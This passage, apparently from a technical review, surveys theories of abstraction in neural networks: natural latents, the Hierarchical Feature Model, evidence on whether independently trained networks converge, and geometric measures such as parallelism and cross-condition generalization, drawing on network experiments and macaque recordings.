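2. Adding X₂ to Λ′ cannot reduce the information about X₁, so I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ′;X₁|Λ,X₂).
3. The first term on the right is at most ε_med. The second is at most H(Λ′|X₂), and so at most ε₂.

Therefore H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂, or ε_med + 2ε_red if the same limit applies to both redundancy errors.

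A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant, so the theorem applies to it in both directions. It is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator determines it, and the largest redundant variable, because it determines all the others. So any two natural latents over the same parts determine each other. A natural latent is also a minimal sufficient statistic of one part for predicting the other.

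### Two agents who agree on predictions

Wentworth and Lorell use the theorem to compare two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂. Each has a latent variable that mediates between the parts, but Alice does not know which latent Bob uses. She can be certain that her latent is a function of his if and only if hers is a natural latent.

One direction follows immediately, because Bob's variable is a mediator and therefore determines any redundant variable. For the other direction, suppose Bob uses X₁ itself as his latent variable, which is allowed because X₁ mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁. Bob could equally use X₂, so Alice's variable must also be a function of X₂. These two requirements are the redundancy condition. The theorem has to assume that Alice's variable is a mediator, since a constant is a function of anything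 Bob might choose.

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* presents the conditions as a way to connect the internals of a network's model to those of a human's. If a person and a network make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and the network's latent variables account for everything the parts share, then those variables determine any natural latent the person uses. This would hold however much the rest of the network's model differed from the person's.

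Both assumptions are hard to meet. An image classifier predicts labels and may have no latent variables that explain how one part of a picture depends on another. A network may also predict better than a person. The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but Wentworth has acknowledged that it can fail when the predictions differ slightly.

### A gas and a coin

Temperature is the standard example of a natural latent. In a gas at equilibrium in a closed container, measuring any chunk that is small compared with the container but still holds a great many molecules gives a precise estimate of the temperature. Temperature is therefore approximately redundant across chunks. Chaotic motion erases most other information that distant chunks carry about one another, so their molecular states are approximately independent given the temperature. This independence requires some distance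 between the chunks, because neighbouring ones interact directly.

The theorem identifies temperature only up to relabelling. Degrees Celsius, degrees Fahrenheit and the logarithm of absolute temperature all qualify, because each determines the others.

Wentworth and Lorell's example of a biased coin shows how large the errors can be. Carol considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which records whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias is an exact mediator and ε_med = 0. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant because the second batch usually has the same median. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first batch's median.

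A rough estimate gives a similar value. A batch of 1,000 flips gives the bias to within about 0.03, so the medians are in real doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. This happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then close to 1 bit.

The theorem implies that the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The factor of 2 allows for an error in each batch. But the first batch determines its own median exactly, so tracking the two errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits.

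The median is not itself a natural latent. The batches share almost 4 bits of information about the bias, but the median accounts for only about 1 of those bits. Someone who knows only that heads came up more often could still learn a lot about the second batch from the exact count in the first.

### Objections to natural latents

Exact natural latents often don't exist. With two parts, an exact natural latent requires functions f₁ and f₂ such that f₁(X₁) always equals f₂(X₂), and the parts must be independent given that shared value. A little noise can rule this out. Suppose X₁ is a fair coin flip and X₂ is a copy that is wrong 10% of the time. They share 0.53 bits of information, but the only variable that both determine exactly is a constant, which leaves all 0.53 bits unexplained. Using X₁ as the latent variable removes that error but creates a redundancy error of 0.47 bits.

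Wentworth and Lorell accept that natural latents do not always exist and expect the interesting ones to be approximate. Grouping observations into larger parts often helps. A single roll of a die reveals little about its bias, but 500 rolls reveal much more. The bias is therefore a good approximate natural latent for two batches of 500 rolls but a poor one for 1,000 separate rolls. Grouping works only when there are many observations of the same kind.

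Critics also object that the result depends on how one divides the system into parts. For example, two particles on a line might always be on the same side of a certain point. If the parts are the two positions, either one is enough to tell which side the particles are on, so the side is redundant information. But physicists could just as well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Then only the centre of mass reveals the side, so the side is no longer redundant.

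Wentworth answers that physics is local, which strongly favours some divisions over others. A learner's senses don't deliver variables that mix the states of several distant regions. Changing the description within one region makes no difference, because both conditions still hold after any invertible relabelling of a single part. The critics reply that the centre of mass is a reasonable variable and that a series of local changes can add up to a global one. Locality suggests sensible parts for a gas, a video or the patches of an image, but it gives less guidance for a concept such as "dog".

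For that concept, Wentworth takes the parts to be large random groups of dogs, each of which reveals the general properties of dogs. Collecting these groups seems to require already having the concept. Wentworth compares this circularity to clustering, in which an algorithm alternates between assigning items to clusters and re-estimating the properties of each cluster. Each step depends on the other, yet the process usually settles on one of a few stable solutions. Someone still has to choose which properties to compare, but Wentworth expects real categories to show up under most reasonable choices.

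Full redundancy may also be too strict for everyday concepts. One atom does not reveal whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, and even a sizeable chunk may not unless it contains DNA, because the information lies in the combination of atoms. Wentworth agrees that requiring a concept to be recoverable from every small part is wrong for most such concepts. A natural alternative is to require that it be recoverable from most random samples of the parts, but this also admits artificial codes in which a modest sample reveals everything even though no single part reveals anything. Wentworth has described the problem as an active research topic.

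For neural networks, the most serious objection is that the theory does not cover how a network encodes a natural latent. Some ways of scrambling information lose none of it and are easy to compute but practically impossible to undo, so a network could encode a natural latent in a form that the rest of the network could not use. Wentworth fully accepted this criticism and planned to work on the encoding. The 2025 theorems still establish only which variables determine which others. In the photograph example, codes B and C are equally good natural latents, although shape transfers to new colours only in code B.

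It is also unproven that trained networks learn natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect it. A system that has to predict one part from another through a narrow channel should favour the smallest mediator, and a system that must cope with missing inputs should favour redundant variables. Neither argument covers how much data or computation the learning would need. Critics of Wentworth's earlier work complained that it lacked major experiments. Wentworth replied that quick checks on small digit-recognition networks had been enough for the immediate purpose of finding the right theory before defending it.

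### A pattern that does not depend on the data

The second proposal goes further and leaves out what the features are about. In *Absolute abstraction* (2024, revised March 2026), Orientale Caputo, Seiffert and colleagues argue that a network needs broad data as well as depth to form abstract features. Similarly, someone who has catalogued Earth's animals and then receives specimens from many other planets needs new categories for the large differences between them. If the catalogue can't grow, they have to drop smaller distinctions, such as the one between whales and dolphins.

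They consider a layer of n units that are each on or off, so its state is a string s = (s₁, …, sₙ) of ones and zeros. Each unit stands for a feature, from the coarsest, s₁, to the finest, sₙ. They study p(s), the frequency of each state across the whole data set, rather than the state that any particular input produces.

The model of broadening data uses ideas from the renormalisation group, a method physicists use to study a material at larger and larger scales by repeatedly averaging out fine detail and then rescaling. Each round has three steps.

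1. Add a new coarse feature s₀ that is on half the time and independent of all the others. It represents a large-scale difference that the old data did not contain.
2. Renumber the features, multiply every probability by 1 − α, and give the remaining α to the featureless state, in which every unit is off. The value of α is whatever keeps the entropy of p(s) the same from round to round.
3. Drop the finest feature, so that n features remain.

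Without the second step, each round would replace an old feature with a random one, and all states would end up equally likely. With it, the process has a single fixed point for each value of α:

p*(s) = [2α/(1+α)] · [(1−α)/2]^m + [(1−α)/(1+α)] · [(1−α)/2]^n.

Here m is the position of the finest feature that is on, with m = 0 for the featureless state.

The formula is easier to understand if we track how many rounds have passed since a single input was last reset. A reset turns every unit off. After k more rounds, the k coarsest units are random and the rest are still off. After n rounds without a reset, all n units are random and the starting frequencies no longer matter.

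When n = 2 and α = 0.5, an input has a 0.5 probability of having been reset in the latest round, which puts it in the featureless state. With probability 0.25, the last reset was one round earlier, so the coarse unit is random and the fine one is off. With the remaining probability of 0.25, both units are random. The table shows the process starting with all four states equally likely, with α held at 0.5 for simplicity.

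| Coarse unit, fine unit | Start | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.6875 | 0.6875 |
| on, off | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| off, on | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| on, on | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

The last two states are equally probable because they have the same finest active feature. When the fine unit is on, the coarse unit is equally likely to be on or off.

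### The Hierarchical Feature Model

This fixed point is closely related to the Hierarchical Feature Model, in which the probability of a state depends only on its level of detail m:

h(s) = e^(−gm)/Z.

The number g controls how quickly detailed states become rare, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The two formulas correspond when α = 1 − 2e^(−g), so α = 0.5 means g = ln 4, but they are not identical for a finite layer. With two features, the Hierarchical Feature Model gives the featureless state a probability of 0.727, compared with 0.6875 at the fixed point. Looking at only the n coarsest features of a model with infinitely many gives the fixed point. Orientale Caputo and colleagues also define a reverse process, which zooms in on part of the data and adds finer features. The fixed point of this reverse process is the Hierarchical Feature Model.

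A second argument for the model is that it has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given average level of detail, so it builds in no other assumption about the data. The number of bits needed to describe a state also increases linearly with its level of detail.

They define a layer's level of abstraction by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its distribution of states and the fixed point. A smaller divergence means a more abstract layer. They call this abstraction "absolute" because the measure needs no task, label or nuisance factor.

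The process provably has a single end point, but that end point depends on the assumptions about each round. For example, it would be different if each new feature were active a tenth of the time. Experiments are needed to test whether training on broader data resembles this process.

### Tests on small networks

Orientale Caputo and colleagues first tested deep belief networks, which are stacked layers of binary units that learn to generate data similar to their training set. The networks had ten hidden layers, shrinking from 500 units to 5. Training began with one narrow set of images, such as shifted and rotated versions of the digit 2, and continued on broader sets that added the other digits, letters, pictures of clothing and finally photographs of animals and vehicles. At each stage, the researchers sampled 100,000 states from each of the fifth to ninth layers and computed the divergence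 per unit from the Hierarchical Feature Model.

The divergence generally fell as depth and breadth increased together. At a fixed depth, however, it fell at first and then rose as the data became broader. The researchers read this as evidence that broader data requires greater depth. It could also mean that these small networks had run out of capacity, since one network's states did collapse when the photographs were added to its training data. The representations approached the model more smoothly when each new data set resembled the earlier ones.

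They also trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. The compressed layer had 12 units, whose activations they treated as probabilities of being on. The divergence from the fixed point fell as they added layers and as they broadened the training data from the digit 2 alone to a mixture of digits, letters and clothing. In a six-layer autoencoder trained on the broadest set, the ten most frequent states were also the theory's ten highest-ranked states.

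Nothing in a trained network marks one unit as coarser than another, so they searched for the ordering of units that brought the network closest to the model, and fitted g as well. Twelve units have about 479 million possible orderings. Choosing the best ordering and g lowers the divergence for every network, but it does not obviously explain why the divergence keeps falling with depth and breadth.

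Orientale Caputo and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only static data and binary variables, with small networks and a limited range of images. The larger difficulty is that p(s) does not indicate what any feature represents. They regard this as the point of the theory, since the knowledge about particular data is stored in the connections that turn a state back into an image. But it means the measure does not distinguish useful features from arbitrary ones.

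Among the codes for sixteen inputs, code B uses its four states equally often, which is the fixed point for α = 0, so its divergence is zero. The divergence is zero for all 24 ways of assigning the shape-colour pairs to the corners of the square, including those in which shape does not transfer. Code C is about 1.7 bits away from the nearest Hierarchical Feature Model, because exactly one of its four units is active at a time. The measure therefore separates B from C for a reason unrelated to whether shape transfers.

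A natural latent describes something specific, such as the temperature of a particular gas, but it may not exist and is hard to find in a network. The fixed point always exists and researchers can measure the distance to it, but it is the same whether the data are animals, letters or clothes. Neither theory covers the directions in which a layer encodes its features.

### Do independently trained networks converge?

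Both papers support their claims with the same body of evidence. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They reported that the larger and more capable a language model is, the more its representations of captions resemble vision models' representations of the matching pictures. Later work extended the comparison to video models and biological vision, and examined the effects of model size, training time and data.

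Comparing two networks is difficult because their units don't correspond, so most measures compare relations between inputs. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how well the similarities between all pairs of inputs in one network match those in the other. A more local measure counts how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can score higher on such measures without being any more alike. One reason is that chance correlations between the units of unrelated layers add up, so with a fixed number of inputs, the expected CKA score grows with the layers' width. Width doesn't affect the chance level for shared neighbours, which is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours and n inputs, or about 1% with 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs. The other reason is that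 researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks get more chances at a high score.

Their correction shuffles the inputs of one network, so that captions no longer belong to their pictures, and recalculates the score many times. This shows what scores arise by chance. If τ is the threshold that chance exceeds only 5% of the time, and the highest possible score is 1, the corrected score is

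max[(score − τ)/(1 − τ), 0].

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. When the reported result is the best match over all layers, the method applies the same search to the shuffled data.

They then repeated the original comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and they found no systematic increase in CKA with model size. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly agreed on which inputs are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are, even at short range. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

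This is good evidence that the agreement on neighbours is not an artefact of size. It is weaker evidence against global convergence, since Gröger and colleagues note that they can report only whether evidence for it remains after correction. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in more than whether they are local or global. Shared neighbours depend on the order of the similarities, while CKA depends on their values, so the different results do not by themselves show that networks agree locally and disagree globally.

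The local result may also depend on the number of inputs. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), *Back into Plato's Cave* found that the overlap between neighbours collapses on larger evaluation sets and concluded that networks share only coarse structure. *From Plato to Aristotle* attributes at least part of the collapse to the method. If the number of neighbours stays at ten while the set grows, those ten lie closer to the input, so the test measures overlap at a finer scale. Two networks might both place a picture of a collie near other dogs but differ in which ten of a thousand collies they place nearest to it.

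### Shared for what reason?

Even real agreement between models might not come from the structure of the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The average CKA score was 0.612 for trained models and 0.864 for models with random parameters. The paper concludes that the networks start out similar because they share a design, and that training makes them less similar. A high score is therefore poor evidence that two models have learned the same abstractions. The result does not rule out learned agreement, though, because training could replace the similarity due to design with a smaller similarity due to the data.

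*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models may also agree because of habits in written language. Concepts that people tend to mention together formed robust clusters in three of the four models studied, but true synonyms with dissimilar wording did so in only one. If the models had converged on meaning, we would expect synonyms to cluster at least as reliably as words that merely share a topic. The paper studied only four models, so it is unclear how far this pattern extends.

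*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also raises a philosophical objection, arguing that convergence does not establish what a representation is about, because two networks can agree by picking up the same spurious correlation, such as the redness of ripe apples. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that supporters of the hypothesis have not settled what the networks are supposed to converge to.

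The evidence tests the two theories less directly than their citations suggest. *Absolute abstraction* does not predict shared neighbours, because two layers could both match the Hierarchical Feature Model while attaching its features to unrelated properties of the images, and their neighbours would then agree only by chance. The theorems about natural latents imply that two models' variables determine each other, but a function that turns one into the other need not keep neighbours together. Agreement on neighbours is therefore evidence about format, which the theorems do not specify. To test the theorems, researchers would have to choose parts of the input, find a variable in one network that approximately satisfies both conditions, and measure how many bits of uncertainty about it remain given the other network's latent variables.

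## Abstraction as a geometric arrangement

The geometric view defines abstraction by the format of a representation, which measures of information and theories of shared variables don't specify. On this view, a factor is abstract in a layer when the layer encodes it along the same direction in every context, so that a rule learned in one context works in the others. Whatever else the layer stores doesn't matter, so codes A, B and D are equally abstract with respect to shape.

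### Measuring the arrangement

Parallelism compares the directions themselves. Among red objects, subtract the average activation vector for circles from the average for squares, and call the result u_red. Do the same among blue objects to get u_blue. The parallelism of shape is the cosine of the angle between these two steps:

α = (u_red · u_blue) / (‖u_red‖ ‖u_blue‖).

The cosine α is 1 when the steps point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite ways. With more than two contexts, α is the average cosine over all pairs of contexts. In code B both steps are (2, 0), so α = 1. In code C they are (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), so α = 0.

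Cross-condition generalization, as in the test on blue objects, measures transfer directly. Shattering dimensionality describes how many different two-way groupings of the inputs a linear classifier could separate using the same layer. The four combinations of shape and colour can be split into two pairs in three ways: by shape, by colour and by XOR. A linear classifier can separate two of these groupings in code B and all three in code C.

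| Code | Parallelism of shape | Transfer of shape from red to blue | Readable shape-colour groupings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 100% | 1 of 3 |
| B | 1 | 100% | 2 of 3 |
| C | 0 | 50% | 3 of 3 |
| D | 1 | 100% | 2 of 3 |

Bernardi and colleagues use the classifier's average accuracy over the groupings instead of counting successes. If the classifier does no better than chance on XOR with code B, code B scores 83% and code C scores 100%. The contrast grows with the number of conditions. There are 35 ways to divide eight conditions into two groups of four. When the conditions sit at the corners of a cube, a linear classifier can separate only 7 of these groupings without error. When they sit at random points in a high-dimensional space, it can separate all 35.

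A code can have both high transfer and high shattering dimensionality. In the codes between B and C, with coordinates (s, c, t·s·c), the parallelism of shape is (1 − t²)/(1 + t²), which is 0.6 at t = 0.5. At that value, without noise, a linear classifier can decode all three groupings, and shape still transfers from red objects to blue ones.

Transfer can also fail when parallelism is perfect. Suppose the red square is at (1, 0), the red circle at (−1, 0), the blue square at (4, 1) and the blue circle at (2, 1). The step from circle to square is the same for both pairs, so α = 1. But a classifier trained on the red objects puts its boundary at zero on the first axis, so it labels both blue objects as squares. Its direction suits the blue objects, but its threshold is wrong for them. Bernardi and colleagues cite this parallelogram problem as one reason parallelism does not guarantee transfer.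 Transfer may also fail if the test conditions lie much closer together than the training conditions, or if noise is strong along a direction that affects the classifier's output.

The result also depends on how one pairs the conditions. With the pairing used above, the 24 ways of placing the four objects on a square give a parallelism of 1, 0 or −1, with eight arrangements at each value. Bernardi and colleagues try every pairing and keep the highest score. The eight arrangements that scored 0 then score 1, because shape has its own axis in them, although the other axis encodes the product s·c instead of colour. A high score on their version therefore means that a factor keeps its direction across some division into contexts, but not necessarily the one the experimenter had in mind.

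### Neurons that track a hidden rule

In Bernardi and colleagues' experiment, two monkeys saw one of four abstract images on each trial and had to either release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. After every 50 to 70 trials, without warning, the correct response to all four images reversed, and for two of them, whether a correct response earned a reward also changed. The images didn't show which rules applied, so the monkeys had to infer this. After a switch, they usually got the first image wrong but then responded better than chance to images they had not yet seen under the new rules.

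Four images under two sets of rules make eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. Three of these splits correspond to context (the set of rules), reward and correct action. The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons: 629 in the hippocampus, 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex. To test transfer for a given split, they trained a linear classifier on three conditions from each group, tested it on the remaining two, and averaged the results over all such choices.

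The first analysis covered the moments before neurons could respond to a new image, when activity reflected the previous trial. A linear classifier could read most of the 35 groupings, and shattering dimensionality was 0.70 in the hippocampus, 0.75 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.74 in the anterior cingulate cortex. Very few groupings transferred to new conditions. Context and reward transferred in all three regions. Action transferred in the two cortical regions but not in the hippocampus, although the classifier could read it there.

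The researchers then tested whether the eight conditions formed a simple box, with one axis each for context, reward and action. They simulated 100 boxes per region, with sides chosen to match the observed transfer. In every simulation, shattering dimensionality was lower than in the recordings. The neurons therefore represented several factors abstractly, while a linear decoder could still read out many other groupings of the conditions. Those groupings add no information about which condition occurred, since a box already distinguishes all eight. But the result counts against the idea that a population of neurons has to lose everything else to make one factor abstract.

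Once the image appeared, shattering dimensionality rose to 0.88–0.89 in all three regions. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a classifier trained on all conditions identified the context about 90% of the time, but transfer to new conditions was at chance. Real neurons thus show the difference between codes B and C. In the anterior cingulate cortex before the image, context could be decoded about as accurately, and transfer was about 80% accurate.

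The geometry was also related to behaviour. When the monkeys made mistakes, transfer accuracy for context dropped by 11 percentage points in the hippocampus and 7 in each of the other two regions. Bernardi and colleagues contrast this with ordinary decoding accuracy, which did not change significantly. But average decoding accuracy also dropped, by 5 to 7 points, and those estimates were about three times as uncertain, so the recordings do not show that decoding stayed the same. The monkeys also knew all eight conditions well. The conditions were new only to the classifier, so the experiment did not test whether the geometry helps an animal in a new situation.

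### Does transfer require straight directions?

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) gives the best argument that parallel directions serve a linear classifier better than other arrangements do. It considers k two-valued factors and a separate linear readout for each, trained by gradient descent on only some of the 2ᵏ combinations. Each readout must classify every combination correctly, including those missing from training, and must give the same probabilities whichever permitted training set it learned from.

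One permitted kind of training set contains only a starting combination and the k combinations that differ from it in a single factor, for a total of k + 1. For shape and colour, that is three of the four objects. Uselis and colleagues prove that the activation vector must then be a sum of separate contributions, one per factor, with the directions for different factors at right angles. Code B has this structure, unlike code C.

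The theorem's conclusion depends heavily on the second requirement, which Uselis and colleagues describe as an idealization. A code can give the right answers without fully meeting it. In the codes between B and C, for example, shape transfers although the steps are not exactly parallel. The theorem also concerns only linear readouts, so it does not rule out other arrangements in a network that later processes the layer nonlinearly. Uselis and colleagues found the structure only in part in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, three families of image models. Models with more of it did better on combinations absent from training.

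### Why training produces this geometry

Bernardi and colleagues also trained a small network to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even and whether they were greater than 4. In the second hidden layer, a linear classifier could decode nearly all 35 groupings of the digits, but only parity and magnitude transferred better than chance. The training targets created this geometry, since the images themselves don't favour either grouping. A 1, for example, looks no more like a 3 than like a 2.

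Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, studied when neural networks develop abstract representations. They scrambled five continuous variables into a code of sparse, highly specific units. The code was built to lose no information, but classifiers trained on half the range of the variables did poorly on the other half. A second network received this code and learned multiple yes-or-no tasks, each dividing the space of the five variables with a randomly placed flat boundary.

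When the network was trained on one task, its activity collapsed onto a line, as in code A, and a classifier for a new question did badly. With eight tasks, such classifiers were over 90% accurate in the half of the space they were not trained on. So the representation became more abstract in the geometric sense as the tasks forced the network to keep more information. Johnston and Fusi's explanation is that the answers to many such tasks depend on the same five variables. Training strengthens whatever part of the activity helps with the answers, and that part has about five dimensions no matter how many tasks there are.

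Unrelated tasks did not have this effect, as the explanation predicts. When Johnston and Fusi divided the space into a grid and randomly assigned each cell to "yes" or "no", the network failed to recover the variables in a strongly abstract form. But a network that learned 15 of the original tasks kept a strongly abstract representation even when it also had to learn more than 45 grid tasks.

These were simulations, but *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks* (Wang, Johnston and Fusi, 2026) proves a theorem about a network with one hidden layer, trained to output the factors themselves. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. In the basic case, all the input vectors have the same length and are at right angles to each other, like the four vectors of code C. The theorem is that every set of weights with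 the lowest possible loss gives a hidden layer with a parallelism of exactly 1 for every factor.

For shape and colour, the inputs to such a network form a tetrahedron, and its hidden representations form a square. The task alone does not require this change, because a linear readout can extract both factors from the tetrahedron. Roughly speaking, the weight penalty causes it, because encoding the product s·c requires larger weights and helps with neither target. The result needs at least two hidden units per factor. In a network of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, each active unit in the best solution responds to a single value of a single factor.

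The theorem also covers cases where several inputs share the same combination of labels, such as pictures of a red square in different positions. In the best solution, inputs with the same labels have the same activation vector. A network that reaches this solution has code B rather than code D, so its hidden layer is both a minimal sufficient representation of the two labels and a geometrically abstract one. The two definitions agree here because the same pressure removes information about position and makes the network encode shape along the same direction for every color.

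Wang and colleagues extend the result to many other activation functions and to inputs that already resemble the targets. The result does not hold for every input geometry, and it assumes that all combinations are equally common. For deeper networks, they prove only that an abstract solution is better than any other solution close to it. A theorem about the lowest loss does not guarantee that training will reach that loss, although it did in their simulations.

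### Shape against the shape-colour interaction

Large networks rarely reach a parallelism of 1. Yang and colleagues explain partial parallelism with a model simple enough to solve exactly. One can always write the average activation vector for shape s and colour c as a sum of four parts:

z(s, c) = m + s·a + c·b + s·c·d.

The vector a carries shape, b carries colour, and d carries their interaction, which is whatever the layer encodes about particular combinations. The step from circle to square is 2(a + d) among red objects and 2(a − d) among blue ones. If a and d are at right angles, the cosine between these steps depends only on ν = ‖d‖²/‖a‖², the strength of the interaction relative to shape:

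α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν).

Yang and colleagues treat shape as the signal and the interaction as noise. Code B has ν = 0, code C has ν = 1, and codes between them have ν = t². If the interaction is stronger than shape, α becomes negative, and a classifier trained on red objects will mislabel most of the blue ones.

Their formula for the transfer error makes this precise. Suppose the blue objects' scores vary around their averages with standard deviation σ and follow a bell curve. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a classifier that learned its direction from red objects makes errors on blue ones at a rate of about

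Φ(−α‖u_blue‖/2σ).

When the averages for blue squares and blue circles are four standard deviations apart, the error rate is 2% at α = 1, 16% at α = 0.5 and 50% at α = 0. The formula assumes that the threshold is at the midpoint between the two blue groups, so it leaves out the parallelogram problem.

The value of α at the end of training depends on the data. Inputs and targets each have their own ν. The targets have a ν above zero if the network must also report something about specific combinations, such as a special name for red squares. For a linear network with one hidden layer, Yang and colleagues prove that training ends at

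α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y))/(1 + √(ν_x ν_y)),

where ν_x belongs to the inputs and ν_y to the targets. If ν_x = 0.25 and ν_y = 0.04, the square root is 0.1 and α is 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. This lies between the inputs' own parallelism of 0.60 and the targets' 0.92. If either ν is zero, training ends at α = 1. Ordinary labels that name each factor separately have ν_y = 0, which matches the result of Wang and colleagues.

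Adding hidden layers moves the last one closer to the targets. At the end of training, ν changes by the same factor at every step from the inputs through the hidden layers to the targets. With three hidden layers, the example gives the following values.

| | ν | Parallelism of shape |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| First hidden layer | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| Second hidden layer | 0.10 | 0.82 |
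| Third hidden layer | 0.063 | 0.88 |
| Targets | 0.04 | 0.92 |

Extra layers therefore help when the targets are more abstract than the inputs. When the inputs are more abstract, the last layer becomes less abstract as the network gets deeper, under the same law.

The size of the initial weights affects how parallelism changes during training but not its final value. When shape is a stronger signal in the data than the interaction, shape grows faster at first, so ν falls and parallelism rises. Shape's growth slows as it becomes well established, the interaction catches up, and parallelism drops back to its final value. Parallelism rose and fell in the same way in Yang and colleagues' earlier image network. Smaller initial weights make the peak higher and longer. As the initial weights approach zero, the peak approaches 1 and the time spent near it grows without limit, so a network could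 look perfectly abstract for an entire training run even if further training would make it less so. With very large initial weights, parallelism does not peak above its final value.

The proofs assume linear units, a highly symmetrical data set and an output layer that is always optimal for the current hidden layer. Yang and colleagues tested the predictions on small convolutional networks that break these assumptions, using pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres with varying backgrounds, sizes and orientations. Across 20 runs per setting, the peak fell as the initial weights grew, the final parallelism rose as the network deepened from two blocks to eight, and deeper layers were more abstract than earlier ones. These trends matched the theory, which was not expected to predict exact values.

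### What nonlinear units do to parallelism

A ReLU layer can turn code B into code C. Suppose four units compute s + c, −s + c, s − c and −s − c. Before the ReLU, these values are new coordinates for code B's square, and the parallelism of shape is 1. For a red square the four values are 2, 0, 0 and −2, and the ReLU changes the last one to zero. Each of the other objects also activates one unit. The result is code C with every activation doubled, and its parallelism is 0. The layer loses no information, since it still distinguishes all four combinations.

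Yang and colleagues prove that such losses are typical in very wide layers whose units have normally distributed values before the nonlinearity. The nonlinearity multiplies parallelism by a factor between 0 and 1. The proof covers ReLU, leaky ReLU and the error function, an S-shaped curve. For code B, their formulas imply that parallelism drops from 1 to about 0.47 after a ReLU but stays at 1 after the error function, which treats positive and negative values symmetrically.

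This is compatible with the perfectly abstract ReLU layers of Wang and colleagues, in which each unit responds to one factor and never receives a negative value, so the ReLU leaves its input unchanged. The two theories also give the same limit for perfect parallelism. Yang and colleagues find that, with clean targets and equally strong shape and colour signals, a ReLU network reaches α = 1 only if the inputs' ν is at most 1. The right-angled inputs in the theorem of Wang and colleagues have ν = 1. Above this value, parallelism falls, and it approaches −1 if the interaction dominates the inputs. A linear network with the same clean targets would still reach α = 1.

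If nonlinearities weaken parallelism, removing one should restore some of it. Yang and colleagues tested this on DINOv3, a large pretrained image model. They replaced the nonlinear function in one block at a time with one that passes its input on unchanged, then measured the parallelism of shape in that block's output. Parallelism rose or stayed the same in all 24 blocks. In the unmodified model, parallelism also increased with depth, so later layers became more abstract despite the loss at each nonlinearity.

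The test on Gemma 4, a language model, covered 18 pairs of languages with 80 word pairs each. It compared the step from a word to its translation, such as from "water" to "agua", across words. Removing the last block's nonlinearity raised the average cosine between these steps from 0.207 to 0.242, and the cosine rose for every language pair. The accuracy of classifiers at telling the languages apart on new words rose from 94.4% to 95.3%, though it fell for one pair, French and Spanish, from 85.0% to 83.8%.

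The accuracy gain is small. The baseline is more informative, because classifiers reached 94% even though the steps for individual words had an average cosine of only 0.2 with each other. This is possible because each step combines a part shared by all words with a part specific to one word, and averaging over the 40 training pairs largely cancels the specific parts. If all the steps are equally long, a new word's step has a cosine of about 0.43 with the average of 40 others. Classifiers can therefore transfer well despite low parallelism between single examples when the training set contains many contexts.

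Yang and colleagues also reanalysed recordings from two macaques, comparing V4, a middle stage of visual processing, with the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a later one. They classified boats, tables, fruits and animals by whether they are natural and whether they have limbs or legs. Parallelism was higher in IT by 0.68 for both properties. Transfer accuracy was 66% in IT and 39% in V4 for naturalness, and 60% and 37% for limbs. The higher values in IT support the theory, but transfer there was only moderately better than chance. In V4 it was below chance, which suggests that the directions tended to oppose each other. The comparison also used only four categories, and 70 of the 88 recording sites in V4 came from one animal.

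### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers who study language models reached nearly the same definition from a different starting point, the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a network encodes high-level concepts as directions in activation space. In the classic example, the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a formal version, in which a concept has a linear representation if changing only that concept always moves the vector by a positive multiple of one fixed direction. Yang and colleagues prove that this condition is equivalent to α = 1. Requiring a positive multiple excludes α = −1, where the steps are parallel but point in opposite directions.

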